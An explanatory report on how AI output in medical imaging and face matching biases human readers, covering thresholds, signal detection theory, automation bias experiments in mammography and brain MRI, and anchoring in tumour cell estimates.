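# Cognitive and technical bias in AI-assisted image analysis

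## How people and AI read images together

In AI-assisted image analysis, a person interprets an image and also sees what a computer model has computed from it. Radiologists work this way when they look for cancer on mammograms, which are breast X-rays. So do some luggage screeners, satellite image analysts, and police or border officers who compare photographs of faces. This report uses radiology's term "reader" for the person who interprets the image in any of these fields. "AI output" means anything the system shows the reader, such as a box around a suspicious spot, a score, a ranked list of faces, or a draft report.

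The argument for pairing a human reader with an AI model is that they make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) report that recent studies cast doubt on this premise because AI output can change the reader's judgment.

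Much of the doubt concerns bias, which can be cognitive or technical. A cognitive bias is a systematic error in a person's judgement; the relevant ones here are those that AI output causes or strengthens. A technical bias is a systematic error of the model that affects some groups, places or conditions more than others. For example, a model has a technical bias if it often misses small tumours on images from one make of scanner because few of its training images came from that make. A radiologist who would have found such a tumour alone, but who signs the report quickly because the screen shows no mark, adds a cognitive bias. Usage varies. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, define bias in medical AI by its results, as any factor that leads an algorithm to unequal outcomes, while Brady and colleagues keep "technical bias"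 for the effects of different scanning techniques. The wider sense is more useful for comparing medicine with other fields.

### What the reader sees

The oldest form of AI output is a mark on the image. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes computer-assisted detection as software meant to "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct attention to" parts of an image that may show an abnormality. It also warns that the reader's performance may depend on the mark's size and shape, whether its outline is solid or dashed, how close it is to the abnormality, and how many marks there are.

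Current breast-screening products usually combine an outline with a suspicion score. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, reproduce two examples from a study with 14 radiologists. The first is a mammogram of a 71-year-old woman with invasive cancer. Four radiologists would have recalled her for further tests when they read the image unaided, and 11 would have when they saw the AI output. The second woman, aged 62, had no cancer; 12 would have recalled her unaided and seven with the AI output. These cases were hand-picked, and in both the AI output moved radiologists toward the correct decision, but they give an idea of how much an outline and a score can influence specialists.

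Other systems colour the image as a heat map, sort examinations into green, orange and red, or give only text. In face recognition, the output may be a list of candidates who resemble a given photograph, or a "same person" or "different people" label on a pair, as Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) describe in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. A missing mark is also AI output, because a reader who knows that the software marks suspicious areas will take an unmarked image as some reassurance that nothing is wrong.

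### From score to mark

Most of these displays are based on a score that the model computes for an image or a region. When the score passes a threshold, the software draws a mark or turns a label from green to red. Someone has to choose that threshold, and the choice matters a good deal.

The threshold at which an AI system flags an examination affects how many cancers a screening programme finds and how many women it recalls. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies by Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), includes a 2023 Danish study that used 257,671 past screening examinations to simulate replacing the second of two radiologists with an AI system. The study tested the same system at two thresholds on its ten-point scale. At 9.57, chosen to match human readers at finding cancers, the simulated programme found 5.53 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 3.36%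 of women. At 9.71, chosen to match human readers at clearing healthy women, it found 5.13 per 1,000 and recalled 2.71%. Raising the threshold by 0.14 points therefore led to roughly 100 fewer cancers found and 1,700 fewer recalls across the whole set.

Most of the studies in the review used the manufacturer's default threshold or set one using a separate set of images. Others chose a threshold to reach a target workload. One Swedish group set its lower cut-off so that about half of all examinations would need no human reading. A threshold may also need to change after a software update. Brady and colleagues cite a commercial breast-screening product whose update changed the recall rate so much that its users had to recalibrate.

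### Who reads what, and when

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram. Many European programmes use two radiologists, who read separately, and resolve disagreements through a consensus meeting or a third reader. Either system can use AI in several ways, which differ in what the reader knows when judging the image.

The simplest arrangement is concurrent reading, where the AI output is available from the start and the reader looks at the image and the marks together. The alternative is to hold the output back until the reader has made a first interpretation. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a German system with such a feature, called a "safety net". If the radiologist calls an examination unsuspicious but the model has scored it as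 highly suspicious, an alert appears with the region outlined, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 cancer diagnoses followed.

AI can also sort examinations before anyone reads them, which is called triage. The German system did this too, tagging 59% of the AI group's examinations as "normal" in the worklist. Radiologists still read them, but in a median of 16 seconds, against 30 seconds for examinations without a tag or an alert. Some of that gap must come from the images themselves, since the model tags the easy ones, and the comparison does not show how much comes from the tag. In the Swedish MASAI trial, a randomised trial of AI-supported screening, examinations that the AI scored from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those it scored 10 went to two. Conti and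 colleagues add that the radiologists looked at the images first without the AI's marks and then with them. In stricter versions of triage, the software clears the examinations with the lowest scores without any human reading, and in some designs it also automatically recalls patients with the highest scores.

Finally, AI can replace one of the two readers. If the AI and the radiologist agree, their result stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Having a person settle disagreements makes this workable. One German simulation left out that step and recalled every woman whom either the AI or the radiologist had flagged. By the study's upper estimate, the recall rate rose from 13.4% to 25.5%.

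Sossavi and colleagues pooled the 13 studies and found that AI-supported screening detected about as many cancers as ordinary double reading (a ratio of 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.07). This result is limited evidence about cognitive bias because most of the studies were retrospective simulations. They combined AI scores with decisions that radiologists had made years earlier without seeing any score, so they cannot measure how AI output affects the reader.

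### Counting the errors

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a reader, a model or a pair of them performs. Sensitivity is the share of real targets they find, and specificity is the share of target-free images they clear. Prevalence describes the image set and is the share of images that contain a target.

Cancer prevalence is low in breast screening. The German programme diagnosed 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women. Reported prevalence depends on whether studies include interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. In the systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, prevalence ranged from 0.64% to 0.71% in studies that counted only cancers found at screening, and from 0.71% to 1.22% in those that also counted interval cancers.

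The rarer a disease is, the less likely an AI's mark is to be correct. In the experiment *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people looked for faulty products with the help of an alarm. Half the products were faulty, and the better of two alarm systems had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so its red signals were right 90% of the time. In the German screening population, only about 5% of an equally good system's red signals would be right, because healthy women so outnumber women with cancer that false alarms for 10% of the healthy women would far exceed correct signals for 90% of the women with cancer. For the same reason, experiments in which many of the images show cancer are an imperfect guide to the clinic. The FDA accepts such enriched test sets because waiting for natural cases would take too many patients, but it cautions that they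 probably alter how readers perform. People miss a larger share of cases simply because the cases are rare.

### Seeing worse, or deciding differently

A reader who begins to miss more targets after an AI system is introduced may be seeing fewer of them, or may be requiring more evidence before reporting one. Researchers can distinguish these explanations using signal detection theory, a model from the psychology of perception, but not from sensitivity alone.

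The theory assumes that each image gives the reader some amount of evidence for a target, represented by a number *x*, which varies with the image and the reader's perception of it. In this example, *x* follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for images without a target and 2 for images with one. The distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is the reader's discriminability, *d*′, which is 2 here. Because the distributions overlap, some images without a target produce a higher *x* than some images with one, so even a careful reader will make some errors.

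The reader needs a cut-off, the criterion *c*, and reports a target whenever *x* exceeds it. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*, then

- the share of targets found is 1 − Φ(*c* − 2);
- the share of target-free images that raise a false alarm is 1 − Φ(*c*).

With the criterion at 1, halfway between the means, the reader finds 84.1% of targets and raises false alarms on 15.9% of the other images. In this example, the AI output affects only the criterion. A reassuring output, such as a "normal" tag, raises it to 1.5, and an alarming one lowers it to 0.5. The last two columns show the results of each criterion for 10,000 women at the German prevalence, 62 of whom have cancer.

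| AI output | Criterion | Targets found | False alarms | Cancers found, of 62 | Women with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 52 | 1,577 |
| Reassuring | 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 43 | 664 |
| Alarming | 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 58 | 3,066 |

(Real screening programmes are much stricter than any of these rows; the German one recalled about 4% of women.)

The reader sees equally well in all three rows. Converting the percentages in each row back into standard deviations and subtracting confirms this, giving 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 in the reassuring row and 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 in the alarming one. In exact terms, the complaint that AI leads to unbalanced decisions means that the trade-off between misses and false alarms has shifted without any new evidence from the image. Psychologists call the position of the criterion "response bias", a third use of the word "bias", and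 often measure it from the halfway point, which would make the values for the three rows 0, +0.5 and −0.5.

A shift of this kind can be correct, because a reader should use AI output that carries information about the target. In the example, the odds of a target grow by a factor of *e* raised to the power 2 for every unit of *x*, so an output that divides the odds by *k* justifies raising the criterion by ln(*k*)/2. The move from 1 to 1.5 is right when *k* is about 2.7, meaning that the reassuring output is 2.7 times as common on target-free images as on images with a target. The criterion should move by 1.3 for a system that is right 93% of the time on both kinds of image (*k* is about 13), and not at all for one that guesses at random. These figures assume that the model's errors are independent of the reader's, which is doubtful when the same images are hard for both. A criterion shift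 therefore counts as a cognitive bias when it is larger or smaller than the reliability of the output warrants. People do not seem to get this right on their own. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), participants given aids of 93% reliability performed below the statistical ideal.

AI output can also change discriminability by directing where readers look. A correctly placed box draws attention to a mass the reader might have missed, while a misplaced one draws attention away from the rest of the image. In face matching, Howard and colleagues found a shift in criterion but no clear change in *d*′, though comparing two faces requires much less searching than reading a mammogram. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) had people search mammograms on which red boxes marked possible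 cancers. One image in ten contained a cancer; the box surrounded it in 60% of those, was elsewhere in 20% and was absent in 20%. Discriminability was highest with correct boxes and lowest with incorrect ones. The participants had no training in mammography, so the effect may differ in size for radiologists. In an eye-tracking study of endoscopy cited by Brady and colleagues, viewers moved their eyes much less and misread normal tissue more often when software marked polyps on the video, which hints at a similar effect in medical practice.

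## Automation bias: accepting a wrong AI output

Automation bias means giving AI output more weight than its reliability and the visible evidence justify. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1990s to describe a problem in aircraft cockpits, where computers meant to prevent human error had made new errors possible.

### From the cockpit to the scan

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which the flight computer, which planned routes, navigated and diagnosed faults, could mislead them. They attributed the resulting errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking", meaning that the pilot relies on the computer's message as a shortcut and stops checking the instruments. A commission error is acting on wrong automated output, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software has boxed a harmless spot. An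 omission error is missing something because the automation did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that has no box around it.

In *Automation*, a 1998 report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow the aid when it is wrong. Eighty students controlled a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges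 or map contradicted. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one student never did.

The students could have avoided all of these errors by checking the gauges. Those with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7 for those without it, because the aid was usually right.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested several ways to reduce omission and commission errors. Working in pairs had no effect on either, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction. Explaining both errors to students beforehand lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

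Researchers have used several terms, with different meanings, for what goes wrong in such experiments. Trust is a belief about the system. Reliance is using its output, wisely or not. Skitka's students did not especially trust the aid, guessing that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. Complacency is checking the automation too little.

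*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) proposed a single model, based on attention, for complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This was true of Skitka's simulator, where the joystick needed constant attention, and it is true of a radiology department where the person reading scans also answers the telephone.

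Complacency can go on for months without doing harm, as long as the AI is right. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, therefore associate automation bias with wrong advice, which triggers it, and complacency with missing advice, which exposes it. The distinction is useful, though a reader who has barely looked at the image may also accept a wrong mark. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that errors with automation may come from the difficulty of deciding under uncertainty, although complacency often seems the natural explanation. A radiologist who studies an ambiguous shadow for a minute and then defers to the software has not been complacent.

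Skitka tested whether people who follow wrong instructions fail to check the other evidence or check it and discount it. She asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft with two engines. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, the gauges show that engine 2 is failing, and the pilot must shut one down. Each student made 18 such choices, each time with the reliability of the computer and the gauges stated. On average, the students showed no preference for the computer. They chose the source with the higher stated reliability and split about evenly when the two were equal. A version about a car's dashboard, with 69 other students, gave the same average result. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the simulator came from a failure to check. That seems right for her task, but checking took no effort in the written scenarios, and radiologists reading a scan have no stated figure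 for the reliability of their own judgment.

The harm from incorrect advice may not depend on whether it comes from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

### When following the AI is the right decision

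Skitka asked how far anyone can establish that automation bias is a bias. This was fairly easy in her simulator, because the gauges were always right and an instruction that contradicted them was always wrong. People reading images have no such gauge, and their own judgement is also fallible, so following an AI that turns out to be wrong may still have been the best decision available.

Suppose that every image either contains a target or does not, that the reader alone is right 80% of the time, and that the AI's errors are independent of the reader's. The table compares an AI that is right 95% of the time with one that is right 70% of the time, over 1,000 images.

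| | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 760 | 560 |
| Only the AI right | 190 | 140 |
| Only the reader right | 40 | 240 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | 83% | 37% |

When there are only two possible answers and the reader and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. The AI with 95% accuracy is right in 190 of 230 disagreements, or 83%. A reader who always follows it gets 950 images right instead of 800, but gets 40 wrong that they would have judged correctly alone. An experimenter who looked only at those 40 would see nothing but errors caused by following the AI, even though following it is sensible overall. The AI with 70% accuracy is right in 140 of 380 disagreements, or 37%, and always following it would lower the reader's score from 800 to 700.

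Whichever of the reader and the AI is more accurate is right in most of their disagreements, even if their errors are not independent. Let *b* be the share of images on which both are wrong. The share on which only the AI is right is the reader's error rate minus *b*, and the share on which only the reader is right is the AI's error rate minus *b*. If the AI is more accurate, the first share is larger for any value of *b*. If the reader and the 95%-accurate AI are both wrong on 4% of images instead of 1%, because the same images are hard for both, they disagree less often and the AI is right in 94% of their disagreements.

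These are averages, but a reader can also see when the target in a particular image is obvious. Suppose a reader is 97% sure of an answer, and is right 97% of the time when that sure. Assuming independence again, the 95% accurate AI would be right in only 37% of disagreements over such images, so the reader should overrule it. Readers should therefore decide whether to rely on the AI by comparing its accuracy with their confidence in the particular answer. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, but in medicine, missing a cancer is usually worse than recalling a patient unnecessarily.

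A commission error alone does not establish automation bias. Establishing it also requires some knowledge of how accurate the AI was, how accurate the reader would have been without it, and what the reader had reason to believe about both.

### Ten correct suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

In Sánchez's view, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide whether a woman needs nothing further, a follow-up or a biopsy. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

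| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. According to the release, the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, and the lead author was surprised that the suggestions affected them at all. The release also reports that several earlier studies had shown that computer-aided detection could impair radiologists' performance on mammograms.

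These differences are very large, but they do not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the comparison is between mammograms with right and wrong suggestions and includes no unaided readings. If the inexperienced radiologists would have chosen the correct category 60% of the time on their own, for example, the right suggestions added 20 percentage points and the wrong ones took away 40. If their unaided score was lower, more of the gap came from the right suggestions helping. The radiologists did not simply copy the suggestions, since all three groups chose a different category for nearly one mammogram in five even when the suggestion was correct.

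Over the 40 test mammograms, the supposed AI was right exactly 70% of the time, the figure in the table's right-hand column. (BI-RADS has more than two categories, so the reader and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, which means the 37% does not apply exactly.) A reader who was right 80% of the time and knew all this should have overruled the AI in most cases where they disagreed.

The radiologists did not know how accurate the AI was, and they had just seen it make ten correct suggestions in a row. A system that is right 70% of the time would do that in about 3% of attempts, and one that is right 95% of the time in about 60%. They therefore had reason to think its accuracy was closer to 95%, and it was reasonable for a hesitant reader to defer to it, at least early on. They had more reason to doubt it as the wrong suggestions accumulated. But unless someone reveals the correct answers,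 readers can discover an AI's errors only by disagreeing with it, and the least experienced readers have the least reason to trust their own judgment over the AI's. The program also displayed its result as a heat map, which may have made a wrong category look as if the image supported it.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong suggestions can lead radiologists away from the correct category, but weaker evidence that the radiologists were irrational. The strongest argument for irrationality is that the images contained enough information to reject the wrong categories, for someone able to read it. The very experienced radiologists saw the same mammograms and the same ten correct suggestions, and they rejected wrong categories much more often.

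Experience helped most when the AI suggested too high a category. In those cases, the average bias score was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The protection was partial, since more than half of the very experienced radiologists' answers were still wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the very experienced group had only five people.

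### False marks on brain scans

Experience made a bigger difference in a later German experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 magnetic resonance scans of the brain's blood vessels. The researchers chose the scans from the records of a practice that uses a commercial AI product, so the AI's errors were genuine. Ten scans had a false mark and ten had only correct marks. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Beforehand, the researchers showed them five correct examples to build trust in the software.

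The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 ("certainly not present") to 4 ("certainly present"). Each group's three radiologists rated all ten falsely marked places, giving 30 ratings per group.

| Experience | Rated 1 without AI | Rated 1 with the false mark | Follow-up MRI recommended, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, up to a year in neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 → 21 |
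| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 → 9 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 → 6 |

Only the residents' changes were statistically significant. Because these radiologists also read the scans unaided, their results isolate the effect of the false marks, which the mammography experiment could not do.

Two differences could explain why very experienced readers resisted wrong AI output here but not in the mammography experiment. First, a reader can check a mark on an artery. The false marks were on loops in a vessel, small branches and the funnel-shaped widenings where branches begin. A neuroradiologist has seen hundreds of these and can rotate the scan to follow the vessel. A BI-RADS category sums up a whole examination, so a reader can't check it in the same way. Second, the radiologists probably had different expectations. Kim's readers said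 that they assumed the software was tuned to miss nothing, and that sorting out its false alarms was a job for humans. Dratsch's readers had been given no such reason to expect errors.

The results also differ less than they appear to. Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms, and the very experienced mammogram readers were least affected by that kind of error, where the suggestion was too high. With only three radiologists in the group, an unchanged count of 19 out of 30 is consistent with either no effect or a modest one.

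Without AI, the residents found 69% of the aneurysms, and with it they found all of them. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment was unusual in that every scan without an aneurysm had a false mark on it. For ordinary practice, Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people have an aneurysm and that the software has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. In 1,000 people, it would mark about 18 of the 20 with an aneurysm and 162 of the 980 without one, so about one marked scan in ten would show a real aneurysm. (Kim and colleagues say one in nine, apparently because they divided the correct marks by the false ones instead of by all marks.) If the residents' scores changed on the marked scans as they did in the experiment, they would find five or six more aneurysms and raise about 24 more false alarms.

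The extra follow-up in the experiment may or may not be worthwhile. Most of it was another MRI scan, which is harmless apart from the cost and the worry. But some patients with a suspected aneurysm go on to an invasive catheter examination, and the readers pointed out that false marks could expose healthy people to its complications.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to order a follow-up for a marked spot even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, in case they were sued. This complicates the idea of a commission error, because a radiologist can act on a wrong output without believing it. The patient gets the same unnecessary scan, but the cause is fear of liability, so better judgement about the image would not prevent it.

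### Two seconds to compare two faces

Time pressure is a plausible cause of automation bias, since a reader with less time has less evidence to weigh against the AI's answer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested this with 129 members of the public, who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was 92.3% accurate. It was wrong on six of the 78 pairs, two for each viewing time.

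The participants were right 65.3% of the time on their own and 78.9% after seeing the system's answer. The improvement was larger with two seconds of viewing than with ten, and participants also switched between "same" and "different" more often (on 17.7% of pairs versus 14.8%). Hua and colleagues point out that people who have had only a glimpse make more mistakes, so they disagree more often with an accurate system and have more occasions to switch. The higher switching rate therefore does not show that hurry made participants more deferential.

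On the six pairs that the system got wrong, its answer reduced participants' accuracy by 44% of its initial level at a viewing time of two seconds, 45% at five seconds and 31% at ten. This suggests that people may accept more errors when hurried, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only two such pairs per viewing time, the experiment could have missed a real effect. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, using an easier set of faces, also showed the expected pattern for reliance, but that result was not statistically significant either.

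Of the experiments described here, this one most resembles the calculation with the 95% AI, and the participants knew it. A person who is right 65.3% of the time and disagrees with a system that is right 92.3% of the time should expect the system to be right in 86% of disagreements. Even when participants said they were "definitely" sure, their first answers were right only 74% of the time. Their best strategy was to accept every answer the system gave, but they switched only about half the time when their first answer was wrong and the system was right. By the definition of automation bias, the group gave the system too little weight, yet still made commission errors.

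Any fallible adviser produces both of these results. The participants could not tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, and whether they switched depended on how confident they were in their own answer. Those who had only guessed at first switched to the system's answer on 30% of pairs when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who were "definitely" sure switched on 6.7% of pairs in both cases.

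The figures could be higher or lower for border officers. Officers can look again at the passport and the traveller after seeing the system's result, which these participants could not do, and they may have been trained to compare faces. But Hua and colleagues cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds for the entire processing of a passenger, and in many systems the officer sees the result before forming an opinion.

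### What staged errors can show about practice

Experimenters choose how often the AI is wrong, and this choice affects the main result. Based on Dratsch's figures, inexperienced radiologists would assign the correct category to 62% of mammograms if the AI were wrong on 30% of them, and to 77% if it were wrong on 5% and nothing else changed. Very experienced radiologists would be correct on 71% and 80%, respectively.

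Sánchez similarly argues that the mammography experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to incorrect advice, but does not estimate the size of the effect in routine screening. The system was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of products in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

The chance that a wrong AI suggestion misleads a reader probably depends on how often the AI is wrong, so multiplying the chance measured in a staged experiment by the AI's error rate in practice could give a wrong estimate of how often readers are misled. Readers who see a wrong suggestion every few minutes may become suspicious, while readers who have not noticed an error in months may hardly check at all. The experiment would then understate how easily a rare error misleads them. It could also overstate this, because a radiologist who must sign a real report may take more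 care than a volunteer. Kim and colleagues, however, suspect that their readers were more thorough than usual, because they were told to look for aneurysms and had no other patients waiting.

For some tasks, the common criticism that staged experiments contain too many AI errors is only partly right. In Kim's experiment, false marks appeared on half of the scans, compared with the study's estimate of about one in six in practice. But about half of the marks in the experiment were correct, whereas only about a tenth would be in practice. A radiologist who uses the software every day would learn to expect marks to be false, and might dismiss them more readily than the residents in the experiment did.

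Studies in which the AI's errors were not planted report less worrying results, though they address a different question. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, gave ten radiology residents the output of a commercial system for 112 consecutive mammography examinations. The residents had read the same examinations without AI four weeks earlier and could see their earlier answers. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings, somewhat more often upward than downward. Of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious, the residents identified 72.0% without AI and 82.3% with it. Some of these changes might have happened without AI because the residents were looking a second time, and the reference standard was the experts' opinion, not a biopsy.

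The Swedish MASAI trial is more informative about patients. According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with ordinary double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Specificity should have fallen if radiologists had regularly recalled healthy women because of wrong AI marks without avoiding as many false alarms elsewhere. Automation bias may still have occurred in individual cases without changing overall specificity, because a false recall caused by a wrong mark can be offset by one that a reassuring score prevented.

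Measuring automation bias directly at a realistic error rate requires many readings. If a system errs on 1% of images, each reader would have to judge about 1,200 images to see 12 wrong outputs, whereas Dratsch's radiologists saw 12 in 40 images. Wickens and colleagues instead examined the first failure after a series of correct outputs. This is closer to the experience of a radiologist who has learned to depend on good software, but each participant provides only one such observation.

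## Anchoring: judgements pulled toward the AI's number

Experiments on automation bias usually record whether a reader ends up with the AI's answer. But many image readings are amounts, such as the width of a tumour or the share of cells that are cancerous, and a reader can move toward the AI's number without adopting it. Psychologists call this shift toward a previously seen value anchoring, and it can happen whether or not the value is informative.

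Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a numbered wheel in front of volunteers, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although the volunteers could see where the number came from. Anchoring affects professionals too. de Brito Duarte and Campos (2024), in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, cite research in which judges' sentences varied with the sentence first demanded.

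There are two main explanations for anchoring. One is insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move toward values they find more plausible, and stop too early. A pathologist who sees an AI estimate of 60% tumour cells might work downward and stop at 45% because 45% no longer seems wrong. The other is selective recall, in which considering whether the anchor could be right brings to mind evidence that fits it. The same pathologist might look first at the most crowded patches of tumour, since those fit 60%, and base the estimate on them. More time and effort should help with insufficient adjustment, whereas countering selective recall takes a deliberate search for evidence against the number. The experiments on medical images measure the size of the shift but do not distinguish between the two explanations.

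Anchoring overlaps with automation bias, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one facet of that bias. But anchoring is a matter of degree, and it can occur even when the reader doubts the source or rejects its advice. Suppose a pathologist who would have said 30% sees an AI estimate of 70%, dismisses it as absurd, and writes 40%. An experiment that counts only accepted answers would miss this shift and record the 40% as an independent judgement.

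Radiologists often use "anchoring" differently. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases in Diagnostic Radiology* defines it as holding to one's own first impression despite contrary evidence. Both kinds can occur with AI, since readers who make an estimate before seeing the AI's output may anchor on their own estimate. Some researchers measure the effects separately. One such experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, changed 30% of the AI's breast-imaging categories by a single step so that the errors would look plausible.

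### How much weight the advice deserves

The usual measure of the shift is the weight of advice. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. Then

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5

A weight of 0 means the pathologist kept their first estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the AI's. A final estimate of 15% would give a weight of −0.25 because it moves away from the AI's estimate, and one of 45% would give 1.25 because it goes past it. The weight is undefined when the AI's estimate equals the first estimate.

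A weight of 0.5 on the AI's estimate can be exactly right. Suppose that the pathologist's errors and the AI's are independent, average zero, and have the same standard deviation of 18 percentage points. Averaging the two estimates partly cancels the errors and reduces the standard deviation to 18/√2, or 12.7 points, which is the lowest that any weighting can achieve. If the standard deviations are *s* for the pathologist and *a* for the AI, the best weight for the AI is *s*²/(*s*² + *a*²). This weight is 0.8 when the AI's standard deviation is half the pathologist's, and 0.2 when it is twice the pathologist's.

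People often give advice less weight than this. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward advice on average, though general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an algorithm moved about 54% of the way. Moving 30% is too little when the adviser is independent and equally skilled, so a reader who moves further may be using the advice better.

A positive weight therefore does not prove bias on its own, just as a commission error does not. The weight is a bias only if it is larger than the adviser's accuracy justifies. Any positive weight on a number from a wheel is a bias, because the number is unrelated to the correct answer.

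### Estimating tumour cells against the clock

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what share of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If the share is too low, the test can miss a mutation that would have guided treatment. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25%. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye. This is difficult because the share depends on the number of cells, not the area they cover, and cell types differ a good deal in size.

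Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 image patches of breast and bowel cancer. Two weeks later, they estimated the same patches again, this time seeing an AI model's estimate for each one. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the patches. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the patches and made substantial errors on the rest. These errors were genuine, and occurred because the model had learned from one dataset and the patches came from three. The screen also showed the cells the AI had detected and some examples meant to explain its reasoning, which may have increased the experts' trust.

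| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Weight of the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The weights come from a regression that predicts each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Across all 560 AI-assisted readings, the weights were 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the 0.44 as a moderate anchoring effect.

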